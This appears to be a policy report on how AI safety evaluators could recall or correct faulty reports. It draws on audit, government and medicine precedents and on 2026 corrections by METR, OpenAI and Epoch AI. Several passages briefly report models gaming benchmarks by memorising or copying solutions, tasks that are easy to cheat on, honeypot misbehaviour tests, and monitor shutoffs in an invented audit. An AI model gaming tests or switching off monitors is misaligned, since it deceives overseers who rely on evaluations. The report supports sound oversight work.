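The report also needs an expiry date, because an evaluator may not learn that the system has changed. The contract should require the developer to announce changes, as the EU's rules on updating model reports do, but developers may forget or not think a change matters. The date should reflect how often the developer updates the system. If a new version comes out every eight weeks and reports last six months, a customer who always uses the latest version could spend about four of those months relying on a report about an old one.

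A developer should not have to pay for a new audit after a trivial change, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a menu. For changes that might matter, the evaluator can run a short retest, which in the invented audit might be 60 new runs. If the rate of monitor shutoffs had risen to 5%, the retest would have a 95% chance of catching it. If the rate had risen to only 2%, the retest would miss it about 30% of the time. Sixty runs without a shutoff support, by themselves, an upper bound of about 4.9%, so a short retest can reveal a large change but can't renew the claim that the rate is under 1%.

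The evaluator should label a report "expired", not "withdrawn", when its expiry date passes or a new version replaces the one it covers. Some customers may keep using the old version, especially if its weights are public, and for them the report expires only when its date passes.

### A proposed recall procedure

The following proposed procedure combines steps from the PCAOB and GAO, with changes for AI. Evaluators could adopt it voluntarily and include it in their contracts with developers.

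An evaluator would open a case when it received credible information that could change a report's conclusion. Typical triggers are a fault in the harness or scorer, a test on the wrong version, a false statement by the developer that the evaluator had accepted without checking, or a change that may have caused the report to expire. Anyone could raise a case, including a competitor or a member of the public, but they would have to identify a specific problem and the conclusion it affects. Simple mistakes would need only a dated correction.

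Each report would name a person responsible for recalls and give their contact details. This person should not have led the evaluation, because the lead evaluator may be slow to accept that the work was faulty. They would need authority to publish a notice without the developer's approval. A very small evaluation organisation could appoint someone from another organisation.

The clock would start with the first credible warning:

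| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 business day | Record the warning and ask the developer to preserve the tested version and its logs |
| 3 business days | Publish a repaired report, a non-reliance notice, or the reason for rejecting the warning |
| 10 business days | If the case is still open, tell users what the evaluator has found so far |
| 30 calendar days | Correct, reissue, withdraw or retire the report, or explain the delay and set a new date |

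If people might be in immediate danger, the evaluator should publish the notice the same day. The exact deadlines are a matter of judgment. The PCAOB uses the phrase "as soon as practicable", which allows for very different cases but makes delay harder to detect. Fixed deadlines are more useful for AI reports because they may expire quickly. If a report is useful for only 60 days, a two-week delay uses up almost a quarter of that time.

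A three-day limit makes some false alarms inevitable, so a notice should state whether the evaluator has confirmed the fault or is still checking it. A customer can then pause a purchase instead of cancelling a contract while the evaluator is still checking.

The evaluator would keep a register that anyone could join to receive notices by email. The register should be private, since a company may not want competitors to know which AI systems it is considering. The developer would also forward notices to customers it had sent the report to. Many readers will never register, so each report should also carry a permanent link to a page showing its current status. Developers that quote the report in a system card should include the same link.

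A notice would identify the report, the version of the model and the claims that readers should stop using. It would explain whether those claims are unsupported, false or expired, and which findings remain valid. It would also give the date of the next update. The PCAOB's advice to stick to the facts also applies, since a reader deciding whether to keep using an agent does not need to know which engineer made the mistake.

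The evaluator would keep every version of the report online, with its status at the top and a dated explanation of each change. GAO instead removes a bad report, which stops new readers from relying on it but makes it harder for existing readers to work out which of their decisions it affected. A prominent warning on every page would prevent most of the danger to new readers. The evaluator should still remove anything hazardous.

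Before closing a case, the evaluator would check whether the same fault affected its other reports. In the invented audit, it would check every evaluation that used the harness for the faulty configuration.

### Pressure, candour and liability

One objection is that recall would give developers another way to pressure evaluators. A developer that dislikes a report could send 40 complaints about minor faults and demand a response to each within three days. A small evaluator might withdraw the report just to get back to work.

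Requiring each complaint to identify a specific problem and the conclusion it affects would help limit weak complaints, and the evaluator could answer similar complaints together. A report, whether favourable or unfavourable, should stay in force while the evaluator checks a complaint, unless the fault already looks real. The evaluator could also publish how many complaints each developer made and how many led to a change, which would make a campaign of weak complaints embarrassing.

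An evaluator who fears losing access may feel pressure to leave a favourable report alone. This pressure is harder to deal with because it may never appear in writing. The contract can at least guarantee the evaluator's right to publish a notice and require the developer to keep the tested version available for, say, a year. If the evaluator also publishes the opening date and outcome of every case, outsiders will notice when one stays open for months, although they still won't know about warnings the evaluator never recorded.

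Another objection is that public recalls discourage candour. Staff who fear embarrassment may not report their own mistakes, and an evaluator that never looks for errors will have few to announce. Suppose two evaluators have each published 50 reports, and each has five with serious faults. If one rechecks all its reports and recalls four, while the other rechecks and recalls none, the second will appear to have a perfect record.

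Accountants have faced a version of this problem. Under the PCAOB's old rule, auditors had no responsibility to review their work after reporting on it, although other rules and inspections might lead to a review. The PCAOB (2024) later expanded their responsibility to monitor completed audits for deficiencies. It also created a non-public form on which firms report the results of their quality control reviews. A firm can therefore tell its regulator frankly about its weaknesses without publishing them, but users of a report may still need to be told that they should stop relying on it.

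AI evaluators could publish what went wrong with a report and which conclusions it affected, but keep the names of staff involved and most of the internal discussion private. This privacy would reduce the harm to candour but not remove it, since colleagues and clients may still guess who was responsible. Evaluators could also recheck a random tenth of their reports each year and publish the number rechecked beside the number recalled. Customers could then see whether an evaluator with no recalls had looked for errors.

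Liability is the most serious objection to issuing a non-reliance notice, because a company that lost money after relying on a report could use the notice as evidence that the evaluator had been careless. The PCAOB advises auditors to consult a lawyer when they discover new facts, partly because state laws may protect the confidentiality of their communications with clients. A footnote to the old AS 2901 excludes audits already the subject of a threatened or pending lawsuit or investigation, but the new version has no such exception.

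Keeping quiet about a confirmed fault is also risky. If five new companies rely on a report each week and the evaluator waits eight weeks after confirming a fault, 40 more companies will have relied on a claim the evaluator knew was unsupported. They would probably have a stronger complaint than companies that relied on the report before anyone knew of the fault. How much stronger depends on the country, the contract and whether the evaluator owed them any duty.

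An evaluator can reduce the risk of a delayed recall by agreeing on the recall terms before the work starts, including an exception to any confidentiality clause. It can also have a lawyer approve a standard notice in advance, so that legal review takes hours instead of weeks. The lawyer should be able to change the wording but not postpone the warning indefinitely.

These steps may not be enough for a small nonprofit, which could run out of money defending a lawsuit it would eventually win. Without more protection, the evaluators with the least money would have the strongest reason to stay silent about errors in their reports. Insurance could help if insurers were willing to cover this work at a reasonable price. Lawmakers could also prevent courts from treating a prompt, accurate notice as an admission of fault, while leaving evaluators liable for carelessness that claimants can prove in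 other ways.

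## Withdrawn reports in finance, government and medicine

Even when there are procedures for correcting and withdrawing reports, the people who issued a report may resist withdrawing it, and its users may already have acted on it. Regulators and auditors have dealt with both problems in public, in cases that range from fraud at an audit firm to a minor update of a government report.

### BF Borgers and its 1,500 filings

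BF Borgers was an American accounting firm with one audit partner, its owner Benjamin Borgers. On 3 May 2024, the SEC (2024) charged the firm and Borgers with deliberate and systemic failures to follow PCAOB standards. Clients used the firm's defective audits and reviews in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023.

According to the SEC, Borgers had his staff copy a client's old audit records, change the dates and pass them off as records of new work. The files described planning meetings that never took place and falsely showed that Borgers and an engagement quality reviewer had approved the work. One employee entered all the sign-offs within seconds, according to the law firm Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024). The entry times would have revealed the fraud to anyone who checked them, even though every signature was present.

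The SEC credits its own staff with exposing BF Borgers, although its announcement doesn't explain what first made them suspicious. The PCAOB had inspected some of the firm's audits in 2021 and published its report in December 2022, warning that the audits it selects may not be representative of a firm's work (PCAOB, 2022). BF Borgers kept practising for another 16 months, until the SEC stopped it. By then, investors could have been relying on the oldest of the filings for more than three years and on the newest for about ten months.

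The firm and its owner settled without admitting or denying the findings. They agreed to pay $14 million in total and to stop working on SEC filings permanently, with immediate effect. In the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024), published the same day, officials explained the consequences for the firm's clients:

- New annual reports could not include an audit report from BF Borgers. Another auditor had to audit every year that the company presented.
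- Another auditor also had to review any quarterly figures that BF Borgers had reviewed, before the company could present them in a new quarterly report.
- Companies waiting for approval to sell securities had to replace any figures that BF Borgers had audited or reviewed.
- A company that dismissed the firm had to announce this within four business days.
- Companies did not have to amend earlier filings solely because of the order, but they had to consider whether those filings had other deficiencies.

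The SEC found that at least 75% of the filings by 369 clients included work that fell short of the standards. Up to a quarter may have included adequate work, but the ban covered those audits too. This was reasonable because nobody could trust the firm's records to show which audits it had really done.

The SEC was more lenient about past filings. An annual report from 2022 may still contain the firm's audit report with no warning on it, and the order did not undo any investment. Debevoise expected investors' lawyers to look for ways to sue the client companies, possibly under legal theories that don't require proof that a company knew about the fraud. The SEC made no allegations against one client, Trump Media & Technology Group, which cut ties with the firm, according to Global Relay's *SEC charges auditor BF Borgers with ‘massive fraud’*.

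Finding a new auditor takes time, so on 20 May the SEC allowed some clients to file their quarterly reports late. The extension was for companies that had told the SEC between 3 and 16 May that the suspension would delay their filings (*SEC Provides 30-Day Extension for Certain BF Borgers Audit Clients*, 2024).

### The Marine Corps' clean opinion

On 20 December 2013 the US Defense Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, gave the Marine Corps a clean opinion on its budget activity for the 2012 fiscal year. The Corps was the first military service to pass such an audit, and the defense secretary praised it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Pentagon withdraws Marine Corps audit approval* (2015). The result was politically valuable because the whole department had a legal deadline to be ready for audit by the end of fiscal 2017.

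Grant Thornton, the accounting firm that did much of the work on the Marine Corps audit, was supposed to finish in December 2012 but took another year, according to a senator's speech in the Congressional Record (2015). Its audits of the two previous years had been unsuccessful because the Marine Corps was not ready.

The Inspector General withdrew the opinion on 23 March 2015, 15 months after issuing it. Blair (2015), in *Withdrawal of DoD Inspector General Report No. DODIG-2014-028*, attributed the withdrawal to transactions in "suspense accounts", which the US Treasury keeps for transactions that it cannot yet match to a valid source of government funds. The auditors had seen no reason to think these accounts mattered to the Marine Corps until the 2014 audit, when they found Marine Corps transactions there, mixed with those of the rest of the department. Nobody had the information to separate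 them, so the auditors could not tell whether the missing transactions were large enough to affect the opinion.

The opinion was therefore unsupported, although it might still have been correct. Daniel Blair, the deputy inspector general for auditing, withdrew it in a memo to five senior offices, including those of the department's comptroller and the head of the Marine Corps. He wrote that the opinion was "not to be relied upon" and promised a revised version once his office had analysed more information. A spokeswoman told Government Executive (2015) that the original audit was no longer available. The Inspector General's office filed the memo under the old report's number, so readers who look up that number can find the warning.

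GAO (2015) was more critical of the Inspector General. It found that the auditors had not done enough to check that the list of transactions was complete, that some of the supporting evidence was reliable, or that the Marine Corps had recorded activity in the right period. It also found that they had not properly evaluated the evidence when they reached their conclusion.

GAO found e-mails from before publication in which the audit team and its managers disagreed about whether the evidence could support a clean opinion. Managers told the team that the Marines had "earned" one and that the documentation needed updating to support it, according to Accounting Today's *Marine Corps Audit Called Heroic Draws Criticism from GAO*. GAO acknowledged that the Inspector General accepted its recommendations but disputed many of its findings.

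Both explanations may be partly right. *USMC Reversal a Hitch in DoD Audit Plans* (Defense News, 2015) reports that the records about the suspense accounts were missing from the Marine Corps' 2012 submission, so the auditors did learn something new. But GAO's first criticism was that the auditors had not done enough to find missing transactions. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the Inspector General's other reports, because if a client withheld records, the problem may be limited to that client, whereas managers who overrule their auditors could have affected many reports. In his memo, Blair gave only the explanation that was less embarrassing for his office.

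The Defense Department could not take back the public praise, and it lost its best evidence of progress towards the 2017 deadline. In September 2015 the DoD Inspector General announced that a different firm, CliftonLarsonAllen, would audit the Marine Corps' 2015 budget activity (*Contract Oversight for the Audit of the FY 2015 United States Marine*, 2015).

### A small correction by GAO

GAO also revises its own reports. *Combating Fraud* (GAO-26-109100) covers fraud risks in federal programs that states administer, such as Medicaid. GAO released it on 23 July 2026 and reissued it on 7 August to add context about recent legislation, according to a notice on the new cover.

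GAO revised two passages about bills in Congress. In the first, it had named H.R. 1533 as calling for states to make more use of tools that help prevent improper payments. It replaced that reference with three other bills (H.R. 8463, H.R. 8464 and S. 4378). In the second, on what agencies must report about fraud, GAO kept the two bills it had already named, added H.R. 8466 and H.R. 8467, and changed its claim that the bills "would address" the problem to "would help address" it. GAO did not change the main fraud estimates or the number of open recommendations.

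No finding about fraud depended on these passages, so GAO could reasonably correct the text and keep the report in force. It put the date and the reason on the cover, where readers would see them. But "additional context" describes the changes incompletely, since GAO also removed a bill from one passage and softened a claim in the other. The notice refers readers to pages 17 and 18, where the passages appeared in the original, but they are on pages 22 and 23 in the accessible version of the revised report. A short list of the old and new wording would have solved both problems.

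The first version stood for only 15 days, but the House Oversight Committee, which had requested it, used it on the day of its release. In the committee's press release, *GAO Report Affirms Oversight Committee Bills to Combat Fraud* (2026), its chairman claimed that GAO had confirmed the value of the committee's bills. The press release listed H.R. 8463 and H.R. 8464, which GAO's passage on payment tools did not name until August. The notice doesn't indicate whether anyone asked for the change. A later piece from Citizens Against Government Waste, *GAO Finds State and Federal Agencies Need to Do More* (2026), cites the August version and identifies it as a revision.

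### Medicines that depended on Synapse Labs

A company that wants to sell a generic medicine usually submits a bioequivalence study instead of repeating the original clinical trials. The study tests whether the generic delivers the same amount of active ingredient into the blood, at about the same speed, as the original medicine. Many companies paid Synapse Labs, a contract research firm in Pune, India, to run these studies.

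An inspection found irregularities in Synapse's data and weaknesses in its documentation and computer systems. At the request of Spain's medicines agency, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a review in July 2023. In December it recommended that the EU suspend most of the medicines that relied on Synapse's studies, and it confirmed the recommendation in March 2024 after a re-examination. The European Commission then made the recommendation binding.

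EMA published a list of the affected medicines. About 35 of the more than 400 under review were initially not suspended because sound evidence was available from other sources. The makers of the rest could have the suspension lifted if they supplied new bioequivalence data. National authorities could delay suspending a medicine for up to two years if it was critically important and patients lacked alternatives.

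Some of the medicines had been on sale for years. Their approval had depended on the studies, so once those were unreliable, each company had to provide other evidence. EMA did not have to prove that any of the medicines worked badly. Patients who had already taken one could not learn from a flawed study whether it had worked as well as the original.

### The cases compared

| Case | How the problem came to light | Time in use | Who acted | How users found out | Decisions already taken |
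|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF Borgers | SEC investigation | About ten months to over three years | SEC | SEC announcement and clients' own filings | Investments stood; new filings needed new audits |
| Marine Corps | A later audit of the same organisation | 15 months | The Inspector General, which had issued the opinion | Memo to five offices, then press reports | Praise could not be undone; the department lost a milestone |
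| GAO-26-109100 | GAO gave no details | 15 days | GAO, the issuer | Notice on the cover | The committee had already cited the first version |
| Synapse Labs | Inspection of the laboratory's work | Different for each medicine, in some cases years | EMA, national agencies and the European Commission | Published list of medicines | Most approvals suspended; critical medicines could stay for a time |

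### What carries over to AI

Blair and the EMA both acted before anyone had shown that the original conclusions were false. An AI evaluator can do the same by issuing a non-reliance notice.

The SEC and the European authorities also separated the warning from the deadline for finding new evidence. The SEC barred BF Borgers at once but gave some clients more time to file. Similarly, a hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule appointments could learn immediately that a safety report had failed, then have a month to find other evidence or another agent. Two years would be too long, because the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. The hospital should get no extra time if the agent could seriously injure someone.

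The medicines that avoided suspension show the value of a second source of evidence. If two evaluators have tested the same model, users may still be able to rely on one report when the other fails. This works only if the evaluators did not share a weak point, such as the same faulty harness.

The Marine Corps case is a reason to have someone outside the evaluator check why a report failed. An evaluator that blames "new information from the developer" may be right, but it may also have skipped a test that would have revealed the problem earlier. Customers need to know which it was before deciding whether to trust the evaluator's other reports. A reviewer from another evaluator could read the file and publish a one-paragraph answer.

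The Inspector General found the problem because it was auditing the same organisation again. AI evaluators often test successive models from one developer, so they can find problems in a similar way if they check their older reports against each new discovery.

### Where the comparison fails

The SEC could judge BF Borgers against detailed, binding rules, including the one on engagement quality reviews, which the firm had broken. AI evaluators have no common standard for their reports, so an evaluator accused of running too few tests or not measuring its scorer's error rate can answer that it never promised to do more. Evaluators could partly fix this by stating in each report which voluntary standard they followed and listing every departure from it. Critics could then hold them to that standard, though evaluators could still choose a weak one.

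Accountants and medical researchers can also repeat the work. The Marine Corps' 2012 transactions won't change, and a new auditor can examine a company's accounts for an earlier year. A drug company can run another study on a medicine made to the same formula. But an AI developer may have changed or deleted the model version an evaluator tested. SecureBio tested three successive OpenAI models between April and September 2026, so a withdrawal after 15 months, as in the Marine Corps case, could concern a model several generations old. The withdrawal would still matter if people were using that model or if the same fault had affected newer reports.

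Reaching users is also harder for AI evaluators. The SEC could identify 369 clients from public filings, and those clients were legally required to keep their investors informed. The EMA could list each medicine by name, and pharmacists and doctors could look it up. An AI evaluator may have to rely on the developer to warn a software company, the software company to warn a hospital, and the hospital to warn the department using the product. If each of them passes on the warning 80% of the time, it reaches the department only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). A public status page would let the department check for itself, but only if it knew the report existed.

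Medicines in Europe need official approval, so authorities can suspend a medicine if the evidence for it proves unreliable. In most places AI models need no such approval, so withdrawing a safety report may not affect the model's sale.

Replacement evidence may also be scarce. BF Borgers' clients could turn to other accounting firms already registered with the PCAOB. There are far fewer AI evaluators, especially ones who can test for biological risks. If one of those specialists lost credibility, the others might need months to repeat its work.

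These are only the cases that became public. When an evaluator quietly decides not to withdraw a bad report, there is nothing to study, so the known withdrawals probably make the process look more reliable than it is. BF Borgers is also an extreme example, since most faulty AI evaluations are probably honest mistakes.

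## How AI evaluation results have been corrected

In 2026 METR, OpenAI and Epoch AI (a research group that tracks AI progress) each announced faults in widely used measures of AI ability. METR corrected its scores, Epoch repaired its test, and OpenAI told people to stop relying on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems). None of the three organizations withdrew a conclusion about whether a model was safe in these announcements.

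Correcting a score replaces one number with another. Retiring a benchmark means that nobody should rely on new scores from it, though old ones may still be useful. Withdrawing a safety conclusion means telling people that a judgment such as "this model doesn't need our strictest safeguards" no longer stands. A corrected score can require withdrawing a conclusion, but only if the conclusion depended on that score.

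### A mistake in METR's curves

METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on about 230 tasks, which would take a skilled person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. The curve is:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR wanted the values of h and β that best fit the results. But its program also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains.

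This matters most for the strongest models, because METR has few tasks long enough for them to fail, so their horizons depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If a curve gives a model an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task, its horizon is h = 2 × 4^(1/β). That is 8 hours if β is 1 and 11.3 hours if β is 0.8.

METR in effect removed the penalty on 3 March 2026. This lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons, the length of task they can finish half the time, by up to 20%. The new estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, was 11 hours 59 minutes. The penalty had also generally made 80% horizons too low, so METR had understated how long a task the best models could finish reliably. METR does not say who found the mistake.

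The error was small compared with the uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecasting post by a METR employee, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR also found that some reasonable choices would have changed the figure by more than the mistake did. Leaving out the public tasks, which a model might have seen in training, would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths might cut the horizon by 25% to 40%.

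METR had made a larger change in January without calling it a correction. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The tasks METR changed or removed generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the revised tasks and random noise. It does not separate the effect of repairing faulty tasks from that of adding new ones, so readers can't tell how much of GPT-5's rise came from correcting errors.

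### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and filtered out the faulty ones. Three engineers checked each problem.

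On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", but the problem description didn't include that name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

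The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty problems among the 138 that OpenAI audited. A strong model had kept failing these problems, so they were more likely than the rest to have bad tests. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, but OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500.

Tests that reject correct solutions lower models' scores, but the benchmark also had a fault that raised them. OpenAI found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce official solutions or exact details of the problems, which meant that their training data had included some of this material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it had memorized a setting that the hidden tests required but the description didn't. Because these faults change scores in opposite directions, nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting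 a fixed amount.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. It had checked whether models remembered Pro's solutions and found fewer and milder cases, but it did not report any audit of Pro's tests. The next day, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of the tests for 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. Many of the tests barely checked what the task required. One test required a wrong answer because it came from a version of the software that still had a bug.

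OpenAI retracted its recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of the flagged tasks broken, or 27.4% of all tasks. Human engineers, five per task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all tasks were broken. The real share could be higher, since the closer reviews did not cover the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

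Frontier models had reached 80.3% on Pro, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points, so at least 10 points came from broken ones. Some of the broken tests were presumably too lenient, and some models may have found the answers elsewhere. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

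### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the original error rate at 7% and mentioned known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

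On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI added a warning to the benchmark's results page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were right. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

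Chance can't explain the difference between 5% and 42%. If 42% of the problems were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty problem only about 0.03% of the time. The early reviewers may have missed most of the errors, Epoch may have later used a stricter definition of an error, or the problems it added after 2024 may have been worse. If missed errors are the whole explanation, the early reviewers caught only about one in eight. That is plausible, since these problems can take a specialist days to solve and a reviewer could easily overlook a subtle mistake.

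The new version raised all models' scores and left their rankings mostly unchanged, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from a marketing agency. Higher scores would be expected if many of the errors were in the answer key, because models had received no credit for correct answers to those problems.

The correction also undermined some of Epoch's earlier analysis. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that models had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the main part of the benchmark, at least once. It guessed that further attempts would raise this to no more than 70%, allowed another 10% for faulty problems, and concluded that models of the time probably could not solve the remaining 20%. Epoch later corrected or removed about 43% of the problems in those tiers, so nearly every problem that no model had solved could have been faulty. That is the extreme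 case, because models had probably solved some of the faulty problems, but the 20% estimate no longer has much support.

### How readers found out

| Result | Time in use | Notice | Old figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 11 days for Opus 4.6, 74 days for Opus 4.5 | A line in METR's log, a post on X, and a full explanation 17 days later | METR replaced them on its tracker |
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | A public announcement asking other developers to stop reporting scores | OpenAI's announcement gave no recalculated scores |
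| SWE-bench Pro | More than four months after OpenAI recommended it | A public retraction | OpenAI's announcement gave no recalculated scores |
| FrontierMath | 19 months after the first announcement | A warning, then a corrected version a month later | Epoch kept version 1 available under its own label |

Epoch's notice was the most useful. Epoch warned readers before its human reviewers had finished, and it gave the repaired benchmark a new version number, so readers can tell "v2" scores from older ones.

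METR's first notice was harder to use. The log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a single line for 3 March: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." Readers who had used an old figure could not tell from that line how much it had changed or in which direction. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions the correction in half a sentence and links to the post on X.

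Outdated figures also remained on the publishers' own pages. After an update in May 2026, the FAQ on METR's tracker still gave GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours 17 minutes. METR had raised that estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes in January, and the March correction could have lowered it by only about a fifth. On 3 June, Besiroglu and colleagues' announcement still gave the error rate as 1 in 20 and did not mention the errors Epoch had flagged in May, although it directed readers to the latest results. Publishers could avoid this by storing each figure in one place and having every page load it from there.

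Results on other organisations' pages are harder to correct. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, chose SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard of AI progress, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Warnings to a benchmark's publisher can also go unanswered. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole benchmark, concluded that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and reported this to its maintainers, but got no reply.

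### From a wrong score to a wrong safety conclusion

OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, and that it uses measurements of its models' abilities when deciding what is safe to release. But in its retraction, OpenAI doesn't name any safety decision that it reopened. Whether a developer needs to reopen a decision depends partly on how it set its threshold.

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that solves more than 60% of a coding benchmark, and its new model solves 50%. The developer then learns that 30% of the tasks are impossible. The model solved 50 of every 70 solvable tasks, or 71%, which is over the limit, so the developer should withdraw its conclusion that the model didn't need the safeguards. But if the developer chose 60% because human experts scored 60% on the same tasks, the experts' score also rises, to 86%. The model is still well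 below them, so the safety conclusion holds even though the published score was wrong.

Overly strict tests and wrong answer keys make models look less capable than they are, so correcting these errors could weaken a judgment that a model was too limited to be dangerous. METR's mistake made 50% horizons too long, so correcting it would not weaken such a judgment based on those horizons. METR's judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold rested partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. If SWE-bench Pro was one of those benchmarks, METR should check whether its judgment still holds without that benchmark's scores.

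Developers also revise their system cards. In September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores and expanded its discussion of what its misbehaviour tests could not establish. The second change affected a safety conclusion, because it gave readers more reason to be cautious about Astra's clean honeypot result. OpenAI qualified that result but did not withdraw it.

In its May verdict on Anthropic's February risk report, METR went further and challenged a safety conclusion itself. But METR could not withdraw that conclusion because it had not issued it.

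When OpenAI retracted its recommendation, it could have published a list of the release decisions since February that used SWE-bench Pro and said whether each would have been the same without it. Even if the list had been short and no decision had changed, outsiders would have known that OpenAI had checked.

### Good practice or weak checks?

Frequent corrections may mean that a publisher looks hard for errors or that it publishes carelessly. Carelessness is the more likely explanation if an easy check before publication would have caught the errors.

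Checking a random sample of 20 tasks would have exposed the problem in SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, such a sample should contain about six broken ones, and the chance that it contains none is less than 0.1%. OpenAI had just found bad tests in a benchmark built in a similar way, and an outsider found bad tests in Pro within a day of OpenAI's recommendation. OpenAI warned in February that Pro was "not perfect", and its later audit was thorough, but it should have checked a sample of the tests before recommending the benchmark to the whole industry.

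METR could probably have caught its mistake too, by inventing results for an imaginary model with a known horizon of, say, 12 hours and checking whether its program gave that answer. METR typically spends at least one to two weeks on a time-horizon evaluation, and several people review any runs that may involve cheating. But these reviewers look at what the model did, so they will not notice a fault in the program that fits the curve. METR does publish its analysis code, so outsiders can look for such faults. It also responded to the mistake by testing its other assumptions, and published the results even though most of them suggested its headline figure was too high.

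Epoch has the best defence. It checked a random sample in 2024, and the check seems to have failed mainly because human reviewers missed errors that AI tools later helped to find. OpenAI also notes that faults in evaluations are easier to detect now than they were even a short time ago. Some of the 2026 corrections therefore reflect better tools, and more will probably follow as publishers recheck older benchmarks. These tools also make new errors harder to excuse, because if an AI model can search a benchmark for broken tasks overnight, an evaluator has time to run that search even in a four-day test.

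On balance, these cases show weak checks before publication and a willingness to correct scores afterwards. They show much less about how the same organisations would treat a mistaken safety conclusion. METR, OpenAI and Epoch lost at most some credibility by correcting a number or retiring a benchmark, but a developer that withdrew a safety conclusion might have to restrict a product it was already selling.

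## What oversight bodies can do about an inadequate report

An evaluator that fears losing a client may leave a bad report in place, and so may a developer that would otherwise have to restrict a product. An oversight body (a public or professional body with authority over auditors, developers or their reports) may then have to step in. To deal fully with an inadequate report, it would need five powers:

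1. to obtain the report and the auditor's working papers, including anything the developer redacted;
2. to order more work, or do the work itself;
3. to publish a warning to people who rely on the report;
4. to discipline the auditor;
5. to reopen the decision that relied on the report, such as a decision to release a model.

A body that has only some of these powers may be unable to use them well. Without access to the working papers, officials will struggle to tell a careful report from one that only reads well. If they can discipline an auditor but not warn anyone, customers may keep using a report whose author has lost the right to practise.

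None of the AI regimes described here grants all five powers in full, though the EU comes closest. Illinois lawmakers focused on developers and California lawmakers on auditors. Most of the rules in both states have not yet taken effect.

### Illinois

The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the first annual audits can fall due. Officials will receive only redacted audit reports, and the Act gives them no express power to demand the full versions or the auditors' working papers. The attorney general could probably obtain both as evidence once a lawsuit had begun, but would first need grounds to sue, and the best grounds might be in the working papers.

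The Act penalizes large developers but not their auditors. A developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if it fails to have the required audit, publish a required document, report a critical safety incident or follow its own safety framework. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives customers no right to sue over violations.

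The attorney general might still act against a bad audit indirectly. If the auditor skipped essential work, the attorney general could argue that the developer never had an audit that met generally accepted standards, as the law requires. The attorney general could then seek a penalty unless the developer commissioned another audit. The developer would reply that it had hired a competent auditor in good faith and that the auditor was at fault. No court has considered the argument because the Act is not yet in force.

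The Act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks, either. The ban does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only large developers face a civil penalty for breaking these rules.

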